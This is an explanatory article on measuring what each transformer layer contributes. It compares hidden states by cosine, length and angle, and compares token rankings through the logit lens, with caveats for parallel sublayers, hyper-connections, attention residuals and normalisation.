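# Measuring what each transformer layer contributes by comparing hidden states and token rankings before and after it

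## What a transformer layer adds to the running prediction

A transformer language model, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT and Claude, predicts text by passing vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds a vector to a running total, and the final total determines the next word. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations behind a model's behaviour, estimate what a layer contributed by comparing the running total just before and just after it.

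When GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", it processes the text through 28 layers. Some of them may move the prediction towards "Paris", while others do little or move it away again. To measure what each layer contributes, we need to define "the prediction" at a layer such as 15, where the model has not yet produced one, and to specify what goes into a layer and what comes out.

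### From text to a next-token prediction

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, word fragments or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Models differ in how they split text. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". A lookup table, called the embedding, then turns each token into a vector. That vector is a list of 4,096 numbers in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, the three models that Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*.

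From here on, every layer adds its result to a running vector at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They preferred this name to "embedding", which many people used for the vector at any depth, because the stream often carries information about tokens other than the one it started from. A state is the value of the stream at a particular point in the network.

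Each layer consists of two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions. At the position of "is", the starting vector encodes only the word "is", so it cannot single out Paris. Attention can bring in information from "capital" and "France", because each position has access to itself and all earlier positions, but not later ones. The feed-forward sublayer (often called an MLP, for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. In its classic form, it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that attention usually routes and combines information, while feed-forward sublayers often transform features and retrieve facts. The claim about facts needs evidence from measurements,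 because nothing in the architecture reserves factual knowledge for feed-forward sublayers.

After the last layer, the model rescales the state (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix that produces one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The open model GPT-NeoX-20B (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. If "Paris" has a logit 2 higher than "Lyon", it is *e*² ≈ 7.4 times as probable, and adding the same number to every logit changes no probability. The model makes a prediction at every position, but its prediction for the word after "The capital of France is" depends on the final state at the last position.

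### One layer in symbols

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the computation of a layer in a notation that suits before-and-after comparisons well. Let $h_l$ be the state before layer $l$, $a_l$ the update from the attention sublayer and $m_l$ the update from the feed-forward sublayer. Then

$$a_l = \text{Attention}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l))$$

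$$m_l = \text{FeedForward}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l + a_l))$$

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l$$

The embedding is $h_0$, and the final state in a model with $L$ layers is $h_L$. Norm rescales each vector to a standard size. Layer normalisation, the traditional choice, also subtracts the mean of the vector's entries. Most recent models use RMSNorm, which only divides the entries by their root mean square. With either method, the sublayer works on a rescaled copy, and the stream itself is not rescaled.

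It follows that $h_{l+1} - h_l = a_l + m_l$. Subtracting the state before a layer from the state after it recovers exactly what the layer added. Applying the last equation again and again gives

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (a_l + m_l)$$

so the final state of a 28-layer model is a sum of 57 vectors, namely the embedding and two updates per layer. The sum does not make the updates independent of one another. Each sublayer computes its update from the state it receives, and that state already contains the earlier updates.

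These equations hold for models that normalise before each sublayer, as most modern ones do. The original 2017 transformer normalised afterwards, which *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) notes makes a model harder to train. In that layout, the state after attention is $\text{Norm}(h_l + a_l)$, and subtracting $h_l$ does not give $a_l$ because the normalisation has rescaled both terms. OLMo 2 is a recent exception that applies RMSNorm after its attention and feed-forward sublayers, according to Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (2026). But it normalises each sublayer's output before adding it to the stream, so the sum still holds as long as $a_l$ and $m_l$ stand for the normalised outputs.

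### Sequential and parallel sublayers

In the equations above, attention goes first and the feed-forward sublayer receives a state that already includes $a_l$. The Llama models have this sequential layout. GPT-J has a parallel one, in which both sublayers work from the same state:

$$m_l = \text{FeedForward}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l))$$

The next state is still $h_l + a_l + m_l$. The only difference is that the feed-forward sublayer's input no longer contains $a_l$.

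The parallel layout was meant to increase speed. When a large model runs on several chips, each chip computes part of a sublayer's output, and the chips have to pool their parts before the computation can continue. The parallel layout needs one pooling step per layer instead of two, according to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), which credits GPT-J with the idea. Black and colleagues report that the layout increased throughput by 15%, with comparable loss curves early in training. They used it in GPT-NeoX-20B but, through an oversight in their code, gave the two sublayers separate normalisations, whereas GPT-J shares one. Both sublayers still start from $h_l$, so $h_l$ is still the "before" state. More recently, *Command A* (2025), on a Cohere model that uses the layout, reports equivalent performance and a significant gain in throughput.

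The right comparison for measuring a single sublayer depends on the layer's layout. In a sequential layer, the feed-forward sublayer starts from $h_l + a_l$, so Csordás and colleagues compare the size of $m_l$ with the size of $h_l + a_l$. A parallel layer never computes that intermediate state. In TransformerLens, a software library for recording the internal states of models, the state between the sublayers is usually named "resid_mid". The library does not provide it for GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Pythia, Phi, Cohere's models and some Falcon variants, according to the documentation page TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.block module*.

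As an invented example with two candidate tokens, suppose the state before a layer gives "Paris" a logit of 1 and "a" a logit of 2, and that attention and the feed-forward sublayer each add 2 to "Paris" and nothing to "a" (ignoring normalisation). In a sequential layer, attention raises "Paris" from 1 to 3, which puts it first. The feed-forward sublayer then raises it from 3 to 5 without changing the order, so attention appears to have made the whole switch. If both sublayers are instead measured from $h_l$, as the parallel layout suggests, each raises "Paris" from 1 to 3 on its own, and both appear to have made the switch. The updates and the next state are the same in both cases.

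Both conventions have a drawback when applied to the feed-forward half of a parallel layer. Comparing $h_l$ with $h_l + m_l$ starts from the sublayer's actual input, but the model never computes $h_l + m_l$. Comparing $h_l + a_l$ with $h_{l+1}$ ends at a state the model does compute, but starts from one the sublayer had no access to. Comparing $h_l$ with $h_{l+1}$ avoids the problem in both layouts, but it treats the two sublayers as one and can hide their separate contributions. For example, if $m_l$ were exactly $-a_l$, the layer as a whole would seem to have done nothing.

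### Two ways to compare the states

Comparing hidden states before and after a transformer layer is attractive because the layer adds to its input. All the states at one position have the same width and belong to the same running sum, and the last of them goes to the unembedding. If each layer instead replaced its input with its own encoding, the difference between the two states would mean little. Elhage and colleagues also note that whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it.

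A researcher can then compare the states as vectors by measuring how far the layer turned the state and how much it lengthened or shortened it. Angles and lengths are better suited to this than individual entries because, as Elhage and colleagues observe, rotating the whole stream, together with every matrix connected to it, would not change the model's behavior. Such a rotation preserves lengths and the angles between states but changes individual entries, so the 200th number in a state, for example, has no fixed meaning of its own.

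A researcher can also compare token rankings before and after a layer by applying the model's final normalisation and unembedding to each intermediate state, a technique called the "logit lens". This gives one possible meaning to "the prediction at layer 15". The source code of the TransformerLens library (*Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py*, 2026) includes a small example with an eight-layer model and the prompt "Why did the chicken cross the". The token "road" ranks 4,443rd out of 50,257 before the first layer and 383rd after it, the largest gain from any layer. Its rank then rises and falls, reaching 79th before the seventh layer, 388th after it, and 7th after the eighth. The example doesn't show whether the eighth layer relied on something the seventh had prepared.

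Some recent models complicate the subtraction. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, keeps four residual streams at each position instead of one. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company DeepSeek-AI gives the rule for the next state as

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)$$

where $X_l$ holds all four streams, $A_l$ combines them into a single input for the sublayer $F_l$, $C_l$ distributes the output over the streams, and $B_l$ mixes the streams with one another. Subtracting $X_l$ now leaves $(B_l - I)X_l$ as well as the sublayer's output, $I$ being the identity matrix, which mixes nothing. How much this matters depends on depth. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, replaced $B_l$ with the identity and measured perplexity, a standard gauge of how badly a model predicts text. It rose by 1.9% when they did this in the last 21 of the 43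 layers and by 41% when they did it in the first 22. In the later layers, then, a difference between states is close to what the sublayers added, stream by stream. In the earlier ones it also contains mixing that does real work. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) makes the general point that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly.

### A changed state and a changed output

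Even with a single stream, a change in the state differs from a change in the model's output. Layer 15's update can affect the output in two ways. It remains in the sum that goes through the unembedding at the end, and it changes the input to every later layer, including layers at later positions through attention. Comparing the states before and after layer 15 measures the update itself, but not how the rest of the network processes it.

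A large change in the hidden state may have little effect on the prediction. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some neurons and attention heads remove what earlier layers added, by adding its negative. They also found that the unembedding interacts mostly with a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, so a large update can barely touch the logits directly. A small update can also change the model's first choice. If the top two tokens have logits of 5.0 and 5.1 in the final state, an update that adds 0.2 to the lower one is enough to reverse their order.

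Researchers have to change something inside the model and run it again to establish an effect on the output. They can, for instance, leave out a layer (a removal test) or copy a state from one run into another. The results can differ from what the state seemed to contain. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the state at the word "Tower" after 20 layers ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Copying that state into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of" changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris", not to "France".

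What a layer contributes also depends on the token position. *MicroLens* (2026) reports tests of Gemma-3-4B-it on a few hundred prompts that ask for the capital of the state or country containing a given city. In the earliest cases, the name of the state or country is readable at the city's token by layer 7. Replacing it there with another state or country can change the model's answer in 92 to 98% of cases. At the position where the model gives its answer, the same information has no effect on the answer.

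## Comparing hidden states by direction and size

An update can turn a state, change its length, or do both. Cosine similarity measures the turn. For two vectors $x$ and $y$, it equals

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

where $x \cdot y$ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and $\|x\|$ is the length of $x$. The value is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Doubling the length of either vector makes no difference, because the lengths cancel out.

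### Two cosines that are easy to confuse

Let $h$ be the state before a layer or sublayer, $u$ the update, and $h+u$ the state after. The state-to-state cosine, $\cos(h, h+u)$, measures how far the update turned the state. The state-to-update cosine, $\cos(h, u)$, is positive if the update points partly along the existing state and negative if it points partly against it.

*Deja Vu* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports both measurements for OPT, a family of open models from Meta. In the largest, OPT-175B, the cosine between the states at consecutive layers was around 0.99 from the second layer onwards, on a sample of web text. The first layer changed the state's direction the most. For attention and feed-forward sublayers measured separately, the cosine between the states before and after the sublayer was close to 1, and the cosine between the state and the sublayer's update was close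 to 0, again except in the first layer. Because the state changes direction so slowly, the researchers could use its value at one layer to predict which attention heads and neurons the next layer would need. Skipping the others made text generation about twice as fast.

Liu and colleagues attribute both cosines to the state being much longer than the update, but this explains only the state-to-state value. Adding a short vector to a long one barely changes the long one's direction. The state-to-update cosine doesn't depend on the length of either vector, so a value near 0 means that the updates were roughly perpendicular to the states.

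### How the two cosines are related

Let $r = \|u\| / \|h\|$ be the length of the update relative to the state, and let $c = \cos(h, u)$. By the definition of cosine, $h \cdot u = rc\,\|h\|^2$. Therefore

$$h \cdot (h+u) = \|h\|^2 (1 + rc)$$

$$\|h+u\|^2 = \|h\|^2 (1 + 2rc + r^2)$$

Dividing the first expression by $\|h\|\,\|h+u\|$ gives

$$\cos(h, h+u) = \frac{1 + rc}{\sqrt{1 + 2rc + r^2}}$$

The table applies this to an update one fifth as long as the state ($r = 0.2$).

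| State-to-update cosine $c$ | State-to-state cosine | Angle turned | Length after ÷ length before |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.000 | 0° | 0.80 |
| −0.3 | 0.980 | 11.5° | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.981 | 11.3° | 1.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.984 | 10.2° | 1.08 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0° | 1.20 |

An update with $c = -0.3$ cancels part of the existing state, while one with $c = 0.3$ strengthens it, yet their state-to-state cosines differ by only 0.004. An update that removes 90% of the state without changing its direction has a state-to-state cosine of exactly 1, the same as an update that only lengthens the state and a layer that does nothing.

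For any $r$ below 1, the lowest possible state-to-state cosine is $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$, which occurs at $c = -r$. With $r = 0.2$ that is 0.980, so an update of this length gives a value between 0.980 and 1 whatever its direction. A high state-to-state cosine is therefore expected when the update is short.

For small updates, the formula simplifies to

$$1 - \cos(h, h+u) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^2 (1 - c^2)$$

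The remaining expression, $r^2(1-c^2)$, does not depend on the sign of $c$. It is the squared length of the part of the update perpendicular to the state, divided by the squared length of the state. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) uses the same kind of expansion to explain why the cosine usually stays high after a change to a single layer.

If a layer's whole update is perpendicular to the state, the formula also gives the update's relative length from the cosine. A cosine of 0.99, as in OPT-175B, means the update is about 0.14 times as long as the state.

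### Cosine score, relative length and angular distance

The cosine score is one minus the cosine similarity between the hidden states before and after a layer, so a layer that leaves the direction unchanged scores 0, even if it lengthens or shortens the state. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the score and lists many studies that use it to judge which layers matter. ShortGPT, which presents a method for removing layers, calls it Block Influence.

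The relative update length, $r$, is positive for every non-zero update, including one that only shrinks the state. But $r$ alone doesn't show whether the update strengthened the state, cancelled part of it or added something perpendicular, so it is best reported with $c$. For a single token, $r$ and $c$ determine all the other columns of the table. A negative $c$ doesn't show what information the update cancelled, because the state combines many pieces of information in one vector.

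Angular distance is the angle between the two states divided by 180°:

$$d(h, h+u) = \frac{\arccos\big(\cos(h, h+u)\big)}{\pi}$$

with the angle in radians. It ranges from 0 for the same direction to 1 for opposite directions. For one token, it ranks layers in exactly the same order as the cosine score. The scale differs, though. Doubling a small perpendicular update roughly doubles the angle but quadruples the cosine score, so the cosine score gives much more weight to a few large turns.

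Mean angle and mean cosine score can rank layers differently when we average over tokens. Suppose layer A turns the hidden states of two tokens by 10° each, while layer B turns one by 16° and does not turn the other. The mean angle is larger for A (10° against 8°), but the mean cosine score is larger for B (0.019 against 0.015).

All three scores are relative to the length of the state, which tends to grow across layers. *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, Moonshot AI, 2026) reports that in models that normalise before each sublayer, this length grows roughly in proportion to depth, so each layer's relative contribution shrinks. An update of length 10 has $r = 0.2$ when the state has length 50, but $r = 0.05$ when the state has length 200. If the update is perpendicular to the state in both cases, its cosine score falls from 0.019 to 0.001, even though its length is the same.

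A change in length alone can also matter in later layers. Each sublayer works on a rescaled copy of the state, so shrinking the state by 20% barely changes the next sublayer's update. But that update is added to a shorter state, so its length relative to the state rises by a quarter, for instance from 0.20 to 0.25. The layer that shrank the state would have a cosine score of 0 even though it gave later updates more influence.

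### What chance alone would produce

Two unrelated vectors with thousands of coordinates are almost always close to perpendicular. If we use one vector's direction as an axis, the cosine between them is a single coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of all $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages $1/d$, and the cosine has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. That is about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions and about 0.009 in OPT-175B, whose states have 12,288 coordinates.

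In 4,096 dimensions, a state-to-update cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero, so a random direction would hardly ever produce it, though it may look negligible on a graph that runs from −1 to 1. The alignment is still weak, because only 1% of the update's squared length lies along the state.

The state-to-state cosine has a different baseline because $h+u$ contains $h$. The useful comparison is with $1/\sqrt{1 + r^2}$, the value for a perpendicular update of the same length as the layer's update. A random update with $r = 0.2$ gives a cosine very close to 0.981, so comparing a measured cosine of 0.98 with a chance level of 0 would wrongly suggest that the layer carefully preserved its input.

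These baselines assume that all directions are equally likely, which isn't true of real states. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) reports an average cosine of 0.885 between the states of randomly chosen tokens in the last layer of GPT-2. Researchers can get a more realistic baseline by pairing each state with an update from a different token or text, which preserves the directions that all tokens share.

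### Which tokens, which texts and which average

Hinostroza and colleagues compute the cosine score at every token, average over the tokens in each text, and then average over the texts, so each text has equal weight. If a sample has one text with 10 tokens and another with 1,000, each token in the short text counts 100 times as much as a token in the long one. Averaging over all the tokens at once would make the result depend almost entirely on the long text.

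Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, follow only the position from which the model makes its prediction. For "The capital of France is", that would be the last token. An average over all five words mostly measures what the layer did elsewhere, including at "The", where the model has no information about France yet. A single position is better for studying one prediction, while an average over long texts is better for describing a layer in general.

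The order of averaging and taking cosines also matters. If two tokens start in the same direction and a layer turns one 10° to the left and the other 10° to the right, the mean of their cosines is 0.985. Averaging the states first cancels the two turns and gives a cosine of 1. A mean can also hide variation between tokens. *Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2024) plots the median and the 5th-to-95th-percentile range, which shows whether a layer acts on all tokens or only some.

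Results from one kind of text may not apply to another, so the sample should resemble the text that the conclusion is about. Hinostroza and colleagues found similar cosine scores for the layers of the open model OLMo across ten datasets, including web text, code and mathematics. This consistency makes the measurement more trustworthy, but it doesn't show that the layers are equally useful for all of these tasks.

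Any direct comparison also assumes that a direction means roughly the same thing before and after the layer. Jiang and colleagues tested this by comparing cosine similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether the same examples are close together or far apart in both layers. Rotating all of one layer's states together would lower the cosine similarity but leave CKA unchanged. In DeiT-S, a transformer that classifies images, the two measures changed similarly across layers, which suggests little such rotation. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the residual connections. The small changes in direction did add up over many layers, and states from layers far apart were almost perpendicular.

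### When a few coordinates dominate

The cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, $x_i y_i / (\|x\|\,\|y\|)$. Timkey and van Schijndel used this to find which coordinates produce the high similarities between tokens in four older language models with 768 coordinates per state. In GPT-2's last layer, one coordinate supplied 76% of the average cosine and three together supplied 97%. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate supplied over 99%. They call such coordinates "rogue dimensions".

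They then removed the largest coordinates and checked whether the remaining ones still gave similar cosines for the same pairs of tokens. In XLNet's last layer, removing one coordinate reduced the squared correlation between the old and new cosines to only 0.028. They also set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured the change in the model's predicted probabilities. The coordinates that dominated the cosine did not have a dominant effect on these probabilities.

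These experiments compared different tokens in the same layer, so the percentages don't carry over to states before and after a layer. The arithmetic does. Suppose a state has 4,095 coordinates of size about 1 and one coordinate of size 1,000. If a layer replaced all the ordinary coordinates with unrelated values of the same size and left the large one alone, the cosine would be about

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000 + 4{,}095} \approx 0.996$$

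The cosine score would be only 0.004, even though the layer had replaced the values in 4,095 of the 4,096 coordinates. The relative update length would also be small, about 0.09, because the one unchanged coordinate is so large that it accounts for nearly all of the state's length.

Some hidden states contain extremely large values, called "massive activations". *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) gives the standard definition, a value that exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median size in the hidden states. Earlier work found that these values occur in very few fixed coordinates, at specific kinds of token, and stay nearly constant through most of the middle layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in the open model Qwen3-4B, the affected token's state keeps nearly the same direction in later layers after the massive activation appears,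 and that this direction hardly depends on the input. The token's cosine score is therefore near 0 in all those layers. This has little effect on the average score over a long text, but in a five-token prompt that one token has one fifth of the weight.

A simple check is to recompute the score without the affected tokens, and again without the few largest coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising, which means subtracting each coordinate's average over a sample of text and dividing by its standard deviation. After they did this, the cosines between words agreed better with human judgements of similarity.

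But standardising changes what a before-and-after comparison measures. Jiang and colleagues, for example, subtract the average state at each layer. The difference between the two centred states is then $u$ minus the average update, so a layer that added the same vector to every token would appear to have done nothing. This helps when studying what a layer does differently for different inputs, but not when measuring everything it adds. Dividing by separate standard deviations before and after the layer adds another difference that the update did not cause. Using the same averages and standard deviations for both states avoids this, leaving only the rescaled update as the difference between them.

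### Attention residuals

So far, the state after a layer has been the state before it plus an update. The Kimi Team's attention residuals replace this running sum. Each sublayer instead receives its own weighted average of the token embedding and the outputs of all earlier sublayers. If $v_0$ is the embedding and $v_i$ the output of sublayer $i$, the input to sublayer $s$ is

$$x_s = \sum_{i=0}^{s-1} \alpha_{s,i}\, v_i$$

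To compute the weights $\alpha_{s,i}$, the model takes the dot product of a learned vector for sublayer $s$ with a normalised copy of each $v_i$, then applies a softmax so that the weights add up to 1. The weights can therefore differ from token to token.

The obvious "before" is $x_s$, the input to the sublayer. The obvious "after" is $x_{s+1}$, the input to the next one, but subtracting them gives

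$$x_{s+1} - x_s = \alpha_{s+1,s}\, v_s + \sum_{i=0}^{s-1} (\alpha_{s+1,i} - \alpha_{s,i})\, v_i$$

Only the term with $v_s$ comes from sublayer $s$. The rest comes from reweighting older outputs. For example, suppose $v_0$ and $v_1$ are perpendicular and equally long, and one sublayer receives them with weights 0.5 and 0.5 and the next with weights 0.1 and 0.6. Even if the first sublayer outputs zero, the cosine between the two inputs is 0.81. A large output can also seem unimportant because the next sublayer gives it almost no weight, even though a later sublayer gives it a lot.

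One way to isolate the contribution is to compare $x_{s+1}$ with $x_{s+1} - \alpha_{s+1,s}\, v_s$, which is the same mixture without the new output. This gives a separate result for each later sublayer, since each has its own weights. We can still compute the state-to-update cosine, $\cos(x_s, v_s)$, but the sum $x_s + v_s$ usually does not appear in the model.

Large models use a block version that restores some of the addition. Su (2026), in *Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 groups its 93 layers into eight blocks. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model in which each block contains eight sublayers, or four full layers. Within a block, the outputs add up to a partial sum, so subtracting the partial sum before a sublayer from the one after it gives exactly that sublayer's output. But the partial sum is only part of the next input, which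 also includes the embedding and the totals of earlier blocks. The partial sum is zero at the start of each block, so its cosine with the sum after the first sublayer is undefined.

### Hyper-connections

DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses several parallel streams, a variant of the hyper-connections that Zhu and colleagues introduced. In the update rule from the previous section, $B_l$ mixes the streams $X_l$, $A_l$ combines them into the sublayer's input, and $C_l$ distributes the output. "Before" and "after" can be defined in at least four ways here, and the definitions measure different things.

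Zhu and colleagues found that, in versions of OLMo with one billion parameters, the inputs of successive layers were much less similar with hyper-connections than with an ordinary residual stream. They took this as a sign that each layer has more impact. *Frac-Connections* (2025) makes the same comparison for a variant that splits the state into parts instead of copying it, and finds intermediate values. Zhu and colleagues' interpretation is open to doubt, because a layer's input depends on $A_l$ as well as on the streams. If one layer takes its input from stream 1 and the next from stream 2, the two inputs may be very different even if the first of those layers added nothing.

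Comparing $X_{l+1}$ with $B_l X_l$, the streams after mixing, avoids this because the difference is exactly what the sublayer added to the streams.

Another option is to add up the streams, as the original design does after the last layer before passing the total to the final normalisation and unembedding. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes the variant that DeepSeek later adopted, in which the entries of $B_l$ are non-negative and every row and column adds up to 1. Because the columns add up to 1, mixing moves content between streams without changing their total. The total therefore changes only by the sublayer's output, multiplied by the sum of the weights in $C_l$, and behaves like an ordinary residual stream. However, a sublayer's input is a weighted combination of the streams, not their total. The rows and columns also may not add up to exactly 1, because the procedure that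 enforces the constraint stops after a fixed number of steps, as *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) points out. Without the constraint, mixing can also change the total, so the change in the total doesn't isolate the sublayer's contribution. In an unconstrained model with 27 billion parameters, Xie and colleagues found that repeated mixing could amplify signals by a factor of up to 3,000.

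A researcher can also compare each stream with itself before and after a layer, if the streams mix little. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026) found little mixing in small four-stream models after the earliest layers. One stream supplied most of each sublayer's input and received most of its output, so following that stream is close to following a single residual stream. Training with most of the mixing switched off changed perplexity very little on familiar text (from 24.51 to 24.54 in the larger model), but raised it from 50.95 to 55.15 on another set of web text. Mixing mattered far more in the first half of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where Zhao and colleagues removed it from the trained model, so researchers need to measure mixing in each model before comparing streams one by one.

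Two streams aren't necessarily interchangeable just because their states are similar. *Ablate and Rescue* set pairs of streams to zero in a model with 781 million parameters, then restored one stream of each pair. Streams 1 and 3 had fairly similar states, but restoring stream 3 undid 82% of the change in the model's output on average, while restoring stream 1 undid 67%.

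## Turning hidden states into ranked tokens

A cosine score measures how much a layer changed the hidden state's direction, but not which tokens that change moved up the ranking. To find that out, researchers convert the hidden states before and after the layer into scores for every token in the vocabulary and compare the two rankings.

### The logit lens

The logit lens does this with parts the model already has. For a state $h$ at any depth:

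1. Apply the model's final normalisation, $N$, to the state.
2. Multiply the result by the unembedding, $U$, to get one logit per token.
3. Sort the tokens by logit.

The logits are therefore $U N(h)$. Applied to the final state, the procedure gives the model's actual output.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the model's real output depends on an earlier state $h$ plus all the later updates, which the logit lens sets to zero. "The prediction before layer 15" therefore means what the model would output if layer 15 and every layer after it added nothing. The model never runs this way in training, so the result may not make sense.

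The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the technique in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, using a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers and 1,600 coordinates per state. The top-ranked tokens in the earliest layers were sometimes nonsense. Later layers produced guesses with the right part of speech or style, and then better guesses. For example, after "model with 175", the top token was "million" at first, but the model's final prediction was a comma (the real text continued with "billion"). By the middle layers, the model's final top choice usually ranked high, even if the order of the top candidates later changed. The most recent input token almost never ranked first, even after a single layer.

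One of nostalgebraist's examples shows why a low rank is weak evidence that information is missing. The text contains the phrase "when people say plasma" and then repeats it up to "say". At that point GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma", but the word ranks low until the last few layers. The model must have stored the word somewhere to copy it. At the position of the first "plasma", the word's rank stays unusually high through the layers, so attention may have copied it from there late in the computation.

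### Projecting the state or the update

We can project the states on both sides of a sublayer, or project the update by itself. Without normalisation the two are easy to relate, because logits add:

$$U(h+u) = Uh + Uu$$

Even then, they answer different questions. In this invented example, the update's own leading token is "zebra":

| | Paris | Lyon | zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits of the state before | 10.0 | 9.5 | −5.0 |
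| Logits of the update | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Logits of the state after | 10.0 | 10.5 | −2.0 |

The layer's update raises the score of "zebra" the most, but "zebra" starts so far behind that this doesn't affect the prediction. The update does move "Lyon" above "Paris", which we can see only by projecting the hidden states from both before and after the layer.

Normalisation breaks the simple addition. RMSNorm divides a vector $x$ by its root mean square, $s(x)$, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, $g$. The logits of the state after the sublayer are then

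$$U N(h+u) = \frac{U(g \odot h)}{s(h+u)} + \frac{U(g \odot u)}{s(h+u)}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching coordinates. Both terms have the size of the combined state in the denominator. If we instead normalise $h$ and $u$ separately, we divide the first by $s(h)$ and the second by $s(u)$, and the results no longer add up to the logits of $h+u$.

The error is largest for the update. If the combined state has a root mean square of 50 and the update has one of 0.5, normalising the update on its own makes its logits 100 times too large. It also removes information about the update's length, because shrinking $u$ a thousandfold leaves $N(u)$ unchanged.

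The remedy is to divide the update by $s(h+u)$, the scale of the state after the update is added. Barez and colleagues point out that for a fixed input, normalisation only multiplies the contributions by a common factor, so researchers can still treat them as a sum. Adding the update changes the scale from $s(h)$ to $s(h+u)$, so the earlier state's contribution to the logits also shrinks or grows. This affects the probabilities but not how that contribution alone ranks the tokens.

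### Whole updates are hard to read

A correctly scaled update can still give an uninformative list of tokens. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, studied this in a 12-layer GPT-2. They used the fact that a feed-forward update is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, the columns of the sublayer's second matrix:

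$$u = \sum_i m_i v_i$$

Each layer has 3,072 of these component vectors, $v_i$, which are the same for every prompt. Only the weights $m_i$ change. Geva and colleagues projected 120 randomly chosen component vectors onto the vocabulary, along with ten whole updates from each layer. Graduate students in language processing then looked through the top 30 tokens of each for patterns that covered at least four tokens. For example, one vector's top tokens included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda".

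For component vectors, 36.7% of the top tokens fitted a concept. For whole updates, the figure was 11.8%, excluding patterns of stopwords (very common words such as "the") and punctuation. Including those patterns raised the figure for whole updates to 46% but barely changed the one for component vectors. For random vectors with similar statistics, the figure was 16%. In a second model, with 16 layers, the share was again higher for component vectors (55.1%) than for whole updates (19.7%).

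One likely explanation is that topics blur together when thousands of vectors are added, while their effects in promoting common words add up. Geva and colleagues did find a small group of component vectors, spread over all the layers, that promote common tokens. But the percentages measure how recognisable a list is to people, not how much effect the update has. The annotators spent an average of 8.5 minutes on each component vector and probably missed some patterns. A readable component vector may also have a weight near zero on a given prompt, so that its topic has almost no effect there.

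Geva and colleagues left out the final normalisation in their main analysis. As a check, they compared the top 30 tokens of each component vector with and without it. On average, the two lists shared 64.5% of all the distinct tokens they contained, so normalisation changed a fair number of tokens but left the lists recognisably similar.

### When the cosine and the ranking disagree

How far a layer turns the hidden state is a poor guide to how much it changes the token ranking. Suppose a model has three coordinates per state and two tokens, A and B, with unembedding vectors (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0). The state (10, 1, 0) gives A a logit of 1 and B a logit of −1.

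| Update | State after | Cosine with state before | Logit of A | Logit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (10, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 1 | −1 |
| (0, −2, 0) | (10, −1, 0) | 0.98 | −1 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 20) | (10, 1, 20) | 0.45 | 1 | −1 |

Adding (0, −2, 0) barely changes the state's direction, because the first coordinate is much larger than the others. But the first coordinate has no effect on the logits, so the change in the second is enough to move B ahead of A. Adding (0, 0, 20) turns the state by 63° but leaves A ranked first.

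The table leaves out normalisation. RMSNorm would divide both logits by the same number, so the order in every row would stay the same. But in the last row the state is more than twice as long, and the normalised gap between A and B falls from 0.34 to 0.15. A large update can therefore make the prediction less certain even when its direction is far from that of any token.

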